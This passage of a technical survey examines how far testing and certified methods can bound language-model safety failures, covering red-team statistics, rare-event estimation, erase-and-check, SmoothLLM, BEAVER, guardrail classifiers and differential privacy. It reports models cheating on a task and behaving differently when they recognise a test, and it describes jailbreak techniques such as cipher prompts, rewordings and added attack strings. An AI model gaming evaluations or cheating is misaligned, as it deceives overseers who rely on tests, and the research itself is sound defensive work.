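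Kaur chose these percentages as illustrations. To measure them, a developer would need to run the same kind of campaign against a model known to have the dangerous capability and against one known to be acceptable. Kaur finds that developers often build models of the dangerous kind but almost never report how often their red teams break them. Without measured rates, the factor of nine is an expert's judgment. The 45% limit requires independent campaigns but not these rates.

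Developers have rarely published enough to calculate even the simple bounds. In a preliminary review, Kaur examined nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025, including those for GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude Opus 4. Only one result included the exact numbers of both harmful cases and tests, and no document reported the correlation between related prompts. The review doesn't cover more recent models.

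### What software engineers found earlier

Aviation engineers ran into the same limits decades ago. Flight-critical parts of a commercial aircraft should have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion failure-free flights by the zero-failure formula, or 3.4 million years of testing on one machine.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that no statistical method could avoid the need for excessive testing. They found that it also applied to reliability growth models, which predict future failures from how quickly engineers have found and fixed faults. They also challenged the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. If the assumption held, engineers could test two versions enough to show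 that each fails at most one time in a thousand, then claim one in a million for the pair. But checking that the versions don't fail together takes about as much testing as checking the one-in-a-million claim directly.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini also concluded in 1993 that testing couldn't establish such extreme reliability, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* recounts. The international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, but accepts that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

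Suppose someone considers every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely before a red-team test. If n prompts produce no failures, the probability that the next n will also produce none is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about 50% when n is large. A system that passes 520 prompts therefore has only about even odds of passing another 520.

Language models are easier to test than aircraft, since a developer can run millions of prompts. But users send leading models billions of queries a day. At a failure rate of one in a million, a billion daily queries would produce about 1,000 failures a day.

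### When test prompts don't resemble use

A bound for one population of prompts implies nothing about another. Suppose a model answers every harmful request written in an unusual cipher, and 1 in 100,000 test prompts uses that cipher. The model will almost certainly pass a test of 520 prompts. The bound of 0.57% will be correct for prompts like those in the test, but an attacker who discovers the cipher will succeed every time.

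Common benchmarks differ from ordinary use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, with 9,089 questions that people had asked chatbots. On a text-similarity scale, benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 with one another and about 0.06 with the real questions. The difference is not necessarily a fault, because the benchmarks represent attacks, and nobody has a large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

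Rewording a request can greatly change the risk, even when the rewording isn't meant to defeat the safety training. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 such versions of each harmful request. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25. An attacker who tries different wordings will get a harmful answer much sooner than one who keeps repeating the original.

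### Models that recognize tests

A test can also be unrepresentative because the model behaves differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Such recognition is becoming more common. In June, for example, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to near the level of US models within months.

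A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for the bound only if it changes the model's behavior. Anthropic looked for such changes in its own audits using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. It found signs that awareness of a test had influenced a specific choice in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its most capable models, and in 36% of those for the earlier Opus 5.5. But the blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic barely estimated how much the behavior changed, or whether it became safer or less safe.

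Other experiments found changes in both directions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work on one task. If they hold more widely, a bound from tests that the model recognizes as tests could be about five times too low.

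Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite error at OpenAI. All six models they studied behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what a test was measuring. Telling the agent it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered the rate. This may help explain the result for Fable 5.2, since the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

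Running more prompts doesn't solve this problem. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, all its answers depend on that detection. A hundred thousand clean answers would show how it acts in tests but wouldn't bound its behavior elsewhere. Developers can also monitor models in use, but in pre-release tests the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

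### Estimating the probability of a rare answer

Researchers have developed ways to estimate failure rates too small to count directly. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so:

1. Make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that shifts it toward harmful answers.
2. Sample answers from the unsafe version and have a judge mark the harmful ones.
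3. Weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that produced it.
4. Add the weights and divide by the total number of samples.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives one once in five. In 500 samples from the original model, testers would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, they would see about 100, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. The estimate of the original model's rate is then 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which is correct.

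The unsafe version should differ from the original as little as possible, because large differences make the weights erratic. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' probabilities for each token, or switch to the original after the first few tokens. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the best settings.

The estimates generally agreed with counts from 10,000 direct samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also estimated how often two models flattered users or made things up in response to leading questions, and was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size.

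These checks don't cover the rarest failures. The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer, so it mostly tested rates above about 1 in 10,000. The direct counts were also imprecise near that limit, since ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. The paper's lowest estimates, down to 5 in a trillion, are too low to check by counting.

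Importance sampling is unbiased, so its estimates are right on average over many runs, but a single estimate can be much too low. If half of the original model's harmful answers are of a kind that the unsafe version almost never produces, most runs will miss them and give an estimate of about half the true rate.

A guarantee would need a proved limit on the weights. Blending the two models equally keeps each token's ratio at or below 2, so if the original model generates every token after the tenth, no weight can exceed 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With 1,000 samples, Hoeffding's inequality would then give an error bound of about 40, which is useless for a probability because probabilities can't exceed 1. The method is therefore an efficient estimator but provides no useful guarantee. Other researchers calculate bounds from a model's output probabilities instead.

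The method also requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses models whose weights are unavailable. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead estimates how much probability lies in the regions of a model's internal activations that lead to a rare event. It stresses that finding one failure is different from estimating its probability.

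### Forecasting the worst query

A developer may also want to predict how a model will respond to untested queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to the query shows an unwanted behavior.

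Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only 1 query in n exceeds. For many kinds of data, the highest values follow a simple pattern, which in this case is

−ln Q(n) = C / n^c

The method chooses C and c to fit the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, then extends the curve to larger n. In the following example, −ln Q(n) halves with each tenfold increase in queries:

| n | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) | Basis |
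|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% | Forecast |

Each query in this test has at most a small chance of getting a harmful answer, but the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to succeed more than a third of the time. The forecast is sensitive to chance because it depends on so few values. If the second measured figure had been 5 instead of 4, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries would be 14%.

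Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used samples of 100 to 1,000 to forecast the results for up to 90,000. They usually measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling many answers but misses answers that give the same information in other words.

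The extreme-value method's forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Some errors were much larger, so the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. In a smaller test that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

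These forecasts are extrapolations that assume the pattern among the ten highest values continues beyond the data. If one query in a million contains a phrase that unlocks harmful answers, a test of 1,000 queries will probably show no sign of it. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time and came with no estimate of their uncertainty, whereas a proved 95% upper limit would be too low at most 5% of the time.

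Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast using their own estimates of each request's risk. They randomly split 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% for the test and 70% to stand in for future use, and reliably predicted the worst future risk. This was an easy case because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first, and versions of the same request would usually have appeared in both.

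Jones and colleagues likewise assumed that future queries come from the same population as the test queries, and they didn't study attackers who adapt. They suggest that developers keep measuring the highest elicitation probabilities after release, when they can update the forecast with real queries and stop the deployment if the risk rises too far.

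## Certified bounds for language models and the safeguards in use

A robustness certificate guarantees that an image classifier will give the same label to every picture within a fixed distance of the original. Since 2023, researchers have tried to prove similar guarantees for language models, mostly to stop harmful requests from getting past safety training. Their proofs cover much less than developers need, and the safeguards in use rely on testing instead.

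### Why text is harder than images

Text is made of discrete tokens, so an attacker can't change a token slightly, as they could a color value. Counting changed tokens also doesn't measure how much the meaning changes. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning with one token, and a paraphrase can preserve the meaning even if it replaces every token. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) describe finding a usable and meaningful neighborhood around a text as an open problem in *Beyond Red-Teaming*.

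A small limit on how much an attacker can change is also harder to justify for language models. Someone attacking an image classifier often wants the change to go unnoticed, but someone writing a jailbreak doesn't need to hide the added text from the model. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) notes that this text can be longer than the harmful request itself.

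Defining the property to prove is also difficult. "The predicted class stays the same" is exact, but nobody has an exact definition of a harmful answer. Researchers instead use an oracle, a program that labels each answer acceptable or unacceptable. It may be a list of banned words, a code analyzer or another model. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) stresses that any guarantee is relative to the chosen oracle. The proof doesn't cover kinds of harm that the oracle fails to detect.

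Bound propagation doesn't solve these problems, because its errors accumulate over a transformer's many layers until the bounds are useless. Researchers have therefore treated the model as a black box, checked only its last layer, or worked with its output probabilities.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues assume that an attacker takes a harmful request and adds up to d tokens to it. Their defense, erase-and-check, tries to undo the addition. For tokens added at the end, it works as follows:

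1. A safety filter checks the whole prompt.
2. The program erases the last token and the filter checks what remains. This repeats until the program has erased d tokens.
3. If the filter flags any version, the program labels the prompt harmful.

Suppose d is 20 and an attacker adds 12 tokens to a request that the filter recognizes as harmful. After 12 erasures the filter sees the original request and flags it, whatever the 12 tokens were. The theorem follows directly. For any set of harmful requests and any addition of at most d tokens,

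share caught after the attack ≥ share the filter flags with no attack

Certification requires only measuring the filter's ordinary accuracy, without running any attacks. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, certified accuracy was 92% on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the task, caught all 120 of its test requests. With a sample that small, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate for similar requests is still about 2.5%.

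The number of filter calls depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a 40-token prompt and d = 20, the counts are:

| Where the added tokens may be | Filter calls |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 619 billion |

With DistilBERT, checking for a single block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt, but checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds. Each extra call to the filter also adds a chance of flagging a harmless prompt. When checking for tokens added at the end, both filters still passed at least 97% of safe prompts.

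Kumar and colleagues also offered faster versions without the guarantee. One, which checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts, caught more than 90% of attacked requests in under 0.03 seconds.

The theorem does not cover attacks that change the original request. If the attacker rewords it, erasing tokens cannot recover the version that the filter recognized. The theorem also does not cover harmful requests that the filter misses even without an attack. With Llama 2 as the filter, these were 8% of harmful requests.

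### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted randomized smoothing to prompts. The defense makes N copies of a prompt and randomly changes a share q of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, a judge decides which answers are harmful, and the system returns an answer that matches the majority verdict.

The method exploits the fragility of attack strings that a computer finds by trial and error. One such attack succeeded on 98% of requests to the model Vicuna and about half of requests to Llama 2. Changing a tenth of the characters in the attack string could reduce the success rate to below 1%.

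The theorem turns this observation into an assumption. It calls an attack string k-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least k of its characters change, and works otherwise. Let a be the probability that a randomly changed copy no longer produces a harmful answer, which follows from k, q and the lengths of the prompt and the string. The defense then succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) aᵗ (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

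This is the chance that at least half of the copies are harmless. With ten copies, it is 99.4% for a = 0.8 and 83% for a = 0.6.

The guarantee for erase-and-check assumes a limit on how much text an attacker adds, while the guarantee for SmoothLLM assumes k-instability, meaning that the attack fails once a few of its characters are changed. An attacker who finds wording that survives a few typos violates the second assumption without exceeding any limit. The theorem explains why SmoothLLM works against brittle strings, but it can't guarantee protection against a new prompt unless the defender already knows that the prompt is fragile.

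The experiments show the same division. Using more than six copies of the prompt with random character swaps, SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of brittle attack strings to below 1% on both models. It only halved the success rate of an attack that writes its prompts in ordinary language on Vicuna and GPT-4.

Instead of calling a separate filter on erased versions of the prompt, SmoothLLM runs the full model N times, typically up to 20. Changing characters in the prompt also makes the answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Another version by Robey and colleagues avoids much of this loss by answering the original prompt if the vote finds no jailbreak.

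### Certifying the last layer of a guardrail

In May 2026, Kezins and colleagues tried to verify guardrails. A typical guardrail classifier represents a prompt internally as a long list of numbers, x. It then calculates a score between 0 and 1, σ(w·x + b), and blocks the prompt if the score is above a threshold. Here w contains the weights of the last layer, b is a constant, and σ is an increasing function. The researchers verified only the score calculation, because its exact worst case is easy to find.

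They passed 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting representations. If the i-th number lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the lowest possible value before applying σ is

Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

This is interval bound propagation for a single layer. For example, let the weights be 2 and −1, with b = 0. If the first number lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 1.5, the minimum is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which gives a score of 0.62. The classifier therefore blocks every input in the box if the threshold is 0.5, but lets some through if it is 0.8.

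This method can prove that a box is safe or unsafe, but every box the researchers tested contained a failure. That result is less informative than it sounds, because some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070. The boxes therefore contained known failures from the start, and scoring the texts would have been enough to find them. When a failure lies away from any known text, nobody can convert that point back into words, and possibly no prompt reaches it.

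A second version replaces the box with a mixture of bell curves fitted to the representations. It calculates the share of the fitted distribution that scores above the threshold, which Kezins and colleagues call certified coverage. They tested two thresholds, one that balances missed toxic texts against false alarms and a stricter one that is low enough to catch all 100 toxic texts in a test set.

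| Classifier | Toxic test texts caught | Certified coverage | Coverage at stricter threshold | Harmless texts blocked at stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 80% | 80% | 3% |
| BERT | 86% | 55% | 100% | 59% |

The coverage figures are exact for the fitted curves, but they do not bound the share of toxic texts a classifier will catch. BERT caught 86% of the toxic test texts when its coverage was 55%. It reached 100% coverage at the stricter threshold by blocking more than half of the harmless texts.

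Kezins and colleagues trained all three classifiers themselves and tested only toxicity. The proof also covers only what happens after the classifier converts text into numbers, so it can't show that a reworded request will fall inside the verified region.

### Bounding a model's answers from both sides

BEAVER, which first appeared in December 2025, can prove that a prompt is safe or that it is dangerous. Wadhwa and colleagues fix one prompt and bound the probability that the model's answer will satisfy an oracle. A language model gives an exact probability for every possible next token, so the probability of a complete answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. BEAVER works through the possible answers in order of probability:

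1. Select the most probable text that is still unfinished or unchecked.
2. If it is unfinished, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token.
3. If it is complete, have the oracle check it.
4. Add up the probabilities of the answers that passed. This is the lower bound. The upper bound is 1 minus the total for the answers that failed.

In the paper's small example, a user asks for a command that lists files, and the oracle rejects any command that deletes files or changes permissions. After eight runs of the model, BEAVER has found acceptable commands with probabilities of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.10, and a deletion command with a probability of 0.09. The chance of an acceptable answer is therefore between 0.58 and 0.91. The gap of 0.33 is the total probability of the answers that BEAVER hasn't resolved.

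Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe if the lower bound is at least 90%, risky if the upper bound is below 90%, and open otherwise. They prove that no method that expands one unfinished text per run can resolve everything above a given probability in fewer runs.

The experiment tested five open models on 300 prompts per task. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with instructions meant to make the model misbehave. The table shows the results for insecure code and toxic text.

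| Model | Code: risky | Code: safe | Code: open | Toxicity: risky | Toxicity: safe | Toxicity: open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 54 | 143 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 | 57 | 146 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 | 59 | 124 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 | 19 | 161 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 | 25 | 120 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

In the privacy test, each prompt gave five names and email addresses from the leaked Enron emails, then asked for another person's address. Because the 300 prompts were drawn at random, a Clopper-Pearson interval could extend the result to the whole collection. With 95% confidence, each of the five models had more than a 10% chance of producing an address from the Enron set on at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in that collection.

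This lower bound is valid only for a narrow population built from 50 base requests. The five examples also shared the target's email domain, so a model might work out an address from the pattern without having memorized it.

A prompt can be proven "safe" and still have up to a 10% chance of a bad answer each time someone sends it. Each proof also covers only one exact prompt, so a paraphrase needs a new calculation.

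On the toxicity task, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a random-sampling method with the same budget. But that method also had to reach certainty, by adding up the probabilities of the distinct answers it drew. Ordinary statistics would need far less computation. A budget of 2,500 runs produces about 78 answers of 32 tokens. If only 25 of them were acceptable, the 95% upper limit on the acceptable share would be well under 50%, which would be enough to call the prompt risky. BEAVER's advantage for such prompts is that it avoids the 5% chance of error.

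The method needs the model's full output probabilities, which outsiders can get only for open models. Answers in the tests were limited to 16 or 32 tokens, and verifying a prompt for code or toxicity took about two minutes. Longer answers would take much more time to verify because they have many more possible continuations.

Wadhwa and colleagues also checked whether models that reason before answering follow their own reasoning. They sampled chains of reasoning from two models and used BEAVER to bound the answers that followed each chain. Among chains that drafted secure code, 22% for one model and 49% for the other led to an answer that BEAVER certified as risky, a risk that a person reading only the reasoning would have missed.

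### Bounds that prove only danger

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (July 2026), Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues explore the same tree of possible answers but deliberately look for harmful ones. They choose which branches to explore by comparing the model's internal activations for harmful and harmless answers. They assume that once an answer becomes harmful it stays harmful, so they can stop exploring that branch and count the probability of every continuation as harmful.

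The search adds up the probabilities of only the harmful texts it has found, so the total is a lower bound on the chance of a harmful answer. Guiding the search through the tree poorly makes the bound looser but never false. The bound can't prove safety, because harmful answers may remain in the unexplored branches.

In one experiment, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, which left the probability of one between 0 and 5.2%. With the same budget of 1,000 tokens, the new method raised the lower bound to about 4 in 10 million. A developer who serves a billion queries a day could care about a rate that low, although this estimate applies only to a single prompt.

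Other bounds were negligibly small. One was below 10⁻³³, so a billion queries a day for a billion years would probably never produce the answer. In several experiments, the oracle only checked whether an answer contained any of three listed terms, so those bounds limit the probability that the terms appear, not the probability that the model gives useful help with something harmful.

When Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of this method and gave it the same budget as BEAVER, it certified fewer prompts as risky and could not certify any as safe.

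### Guardrail prompts with a limited miss rate

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, November 2026) takes a statistical approach to proving safety. Developers can turn a general language model into a guardrail by instructing it to answer "block" or "allow". Many hosted models don't reveal their probabilities, so developers have no threshold to tune and can adjust only the instructions. Jawad and colleagues look for instructions that let through as many harmless requests as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks below a chosen limit.

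The simpler procedure, CPS, writes 20 candidate sets of instructions using training data, then tests each on a separate collection of attacks. It calculates a Clopper-Pearson upper limit on each candidate's miss rate, corrected for testing 20 candidates. Among the candidates whose upper limit is below the maximum allowed miss rate, it chooses the one that allows the most harmless requests. If none qualifies, it abstains.

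For an overall error rate of 10%, each candidate gets an error rate of 0.5%. Certifying a miss rate below 10% then takes at least 51 attacks with no misses, and certifying one below 1% takes at least 528.

CPS abstained in 4 of 12 settings for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. A more elaborate procedure, CRISP, uses the certification results to write better instructions. Reusing the results this way would normally invalidate the statistics, because the instructions would gradually adapt to the test collection. CRISP avoids this by revealing only limited information about each result and stopping when its allowance runs out. It found instructions that qualified in all 12 settings.

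The limits held on fresh test data, but strict limits blocked many harmless requests. The table shows CRISP's results on BIPIA, a collection of prompt injections, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge.

| Limit on missed attacks | Attacks missed in the test | Harmless cases allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 78% |
| 20% | 14% | 85% |
| 30% | 18% | 89% |

PIGuard, a classifier trained for this purpose, missed 15% of attacks and allowed 86% of harmless cases, so the certified instructions did about as well at the 20% limit.

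Like other statistical bounds, this one doesn't cover a new mix of attacks or an attacker who adapts. Jawad and colleagues did test attackers who could make up to 100 attempts per request. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the instructions certified at 10% missed no more than 7%, while those from an ordinary optimizer missed 80%. This result is encouraging but, as the researchers make clear, it is heuristic evidence.

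### Constitutional Classifiers

Developers' first safeguard is safety training, which teaches the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) cites Claude's training to refuse questions about producing biological or chemical weapons, but acknowledges that such models remain vulnerable. Anthropic therefore added guardrails, which have no proven bound on failure.

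*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version. Developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what isn't, such as helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model generates examples of both kinds, which are used to train two classifiers. One screens each prompt, and the other checks the answer as it is generated and can stop it at any token.

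In automated tests, the model refused 14% of jailbreak attempts without the classifiers and more than 95% with them. The classifiers therefore stopped about 94% of the attempts that would have got past safety training alone. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

Most of the human testing was on an earlier prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, though some harmful information got out. These results are for the prototype, which refused far more harmless requests than the later version, to which the 0.38% figure applies.

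This testing gives only a modest bound, even on generous assumptions. If all 405 people had run independent campaigns and failed, the 95% upper limit on the next similar campaign's chance of success would be 0.74%. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* also reports that a bug bounty did find one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on most questions in a field.

In the latest version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with its prompt. This needed 50% more computation. They then added a smaller classifier that screens all traffic and passes only about 10% of it to the larger one. The final design also uses linear probes, which calculate a risk score from activations the main model has already produced, so they need very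 little extra computation.

The final system uses less than 1/40 as much compute as the exchange classifier and roughly 1/27 as much as the original pair. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests.

Red-teamers attacked each version. Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

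| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage system without probes | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The exchange classifier's rate was less than half the original pair's, but two vulnerabilities are limited evidence. If both systems were equally strong, a result at least this favorable to the exchange classifier would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The comparison is weaker still because queries in the same campaign are related. The time red-teamers took is some evidence of an improvement. They found four universal jailbreaks for the original pair after an average of 27 hours, and one for the exchange classifier after 100 hours.

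In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, the final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, and no attack got it to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an undefended model does. The two-stage system had also passed that test in the bounty program, but experts working outside the program later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. Adaptive attacks have defeated many published defenses for language models, and Cunningham and colleagues accept that no defense is perfectly robust.

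### What a guarantee would add to a deployed guardrail

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic chose a threshold for the exchange classifier that would refuse 0.1% of a collection of real conversations, then measured how well it resisted attack. Jawad and colleagues instead fix the maximum miss rate and accept whatever false refusals result. With the miss rate limited to 10% on BIPIA, their guardrail blocked 22% of harmless cases. The datasets are too different for a direct comparison, but a company with millions of ordinary users could not refuse anything close to a fifth of their requests.

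A deployed classifier combined with erase-and-check would need to run 21 checks instead of one to cover up to 20 tokens added to the end of a prompt. If each check wrongly flagged 0.05% of prompts, false refusals could rise to as much as 1.05%. The developer would get a guarantee against this kind of attack, but attackers could switch to rewording their prompts.

Developers rely on layers of safeguards instead. Sharma and colleagues compare their system to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in the others. As with separately written versions of a program, multiplying the layers' miss rates doesn't give a reliable miss rate for the system, because an attacker looks for prompts that defeat every layer at once. Anthropic avoided this problem by testing the whole system.

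Layered safeguards help only while the developer controls the system. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that anyone who downloads an open model can remove its guardrails, leaving only the behavior built into the weights. BEAVER can measure that behavior for particular prompts, and the BEAVER paper suggests publishing certified risk rates with a model. When a company hosts its own AI agents, developers can also restrict which actions the agents can take, a protection that doesn't depend on recognizing harmful text.

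## Guarantees built into training and system design

Some guarantees come from the procedure that trains a network or from the program that carries out its decisions, so they don't require analyzing the network itself. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a trained model or a published statistic. CaMeL, a design for AI agents, prevents instructions hidden in a document from changing an agent's plan.

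### The definition of differential privacy

Language models memorize some of their training data, and attackers have extracted passages word for word. Differential privacy limits such leaks by keeping the probability of each training outcome almost the same whether or not the data include a particular record.

Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, give the standard definition. A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes E,

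P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ E) + δ

If δ is zero, no outcome can be more than e^ε times as likely with one dataset as with the other. A positive δ allows a small departure from this limit. For a dataset of N records, δ should be smaller than 1/N, because publishing one random record in full would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N.

Randomized response, a survey method from 1965, is a simple example of differential privacy. Suppose each person answers a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 75% and lies otherwise. Someone whose true answer is yes is then three times as likely to say "yes" as someone whose true answer is no, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. No single answer reveals much, but researchers can estimate the true share. If 40% of people say yes, the true share is about 30%, because 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 70% = 40%.

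ε limits how sure an attacker can become that the developer trained the model on a particular record. Ignoring δ, the attacker's odds can rise by a factor of at most e^ε, so an attacker who starts at even odds can reach a probability of at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

| ε | Highest certainty, starting from even odds | Highest certainty, starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.7% |
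| 4 | 98% | 5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 75% |

The guarantee covers only what an attacker learns because of one person's record. If medical data show that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can draw conclusions about a smoker who never took part in the study.

Nobody can weaken the guarantee by processing the output further, unless they go back to the original data. If an organization publishes several outputs from the same data, it can calculate a limit on the total privacy loss. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues know of no traditional method of protecting statistics that has both properties and also lets an organization publish exactly how the method works.

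### Replacing data swapping in the US census

The US Census Bureau must publish detailed statistics while keeping each person's answers confidential. For the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses, it relied on swapping, a heuristic that exchanges some households' records with those of similar households elsewhere. The Bureau kept the details secret because publishing them would have weakened the protection.

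The Bureau's researchers later attacked the 2010 census, which had produced more than 150 billion statistics about 309 million people. Each statistic is in effect an equation about individual records. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) solved the equations from 34 of the 180 sets of tables to obtain each person's census block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity. Using only published data, an attacker could verify that the records for 97 million people exactly matched the Bureau's confidential file of swapped records. The attacker could also infer, with 95% accuracy, the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from most of their block.

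Critics disputed the claim that an earlier version of this attack had reidentified 179 million people. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each assigns different identities to the records. The figure of 97 million partly answers this objection, since it counts only people in blocks where the attacker can verify the reconstruction. The number of people a real attacker could name still depends on the quality of the outside data used to match records to names, as *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) acknowledges.

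For the 2020 census, the U.S. Census Bureau replaced swapping with TopDown, a differentially private algorithm. TopDown adds random noise to counts at every geographic level, then adjusts them so that none is negative and smaller areas add up to larger ones. *Formal Privacy Guarantees with Invariant Statistics* (2024) describes how the Bureau left some counts exact, including each state's population and the number of housing units in each block. The privacy guarantee doesn't cover what those counts reveal.

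Many data users complained that the noise made the statistics inaccurate. *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2023), the first independent evaluation, found that TopDown was about as accurate as swapping. Errors from both methods were generally no larger than those from undercounting and missing answers, but could be large compared with the population of a small place. Swapping had attracted less criticism partly because its errors were hidden. Before 2020, users tended to treat published counts as the truth, according to *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census* (2025).

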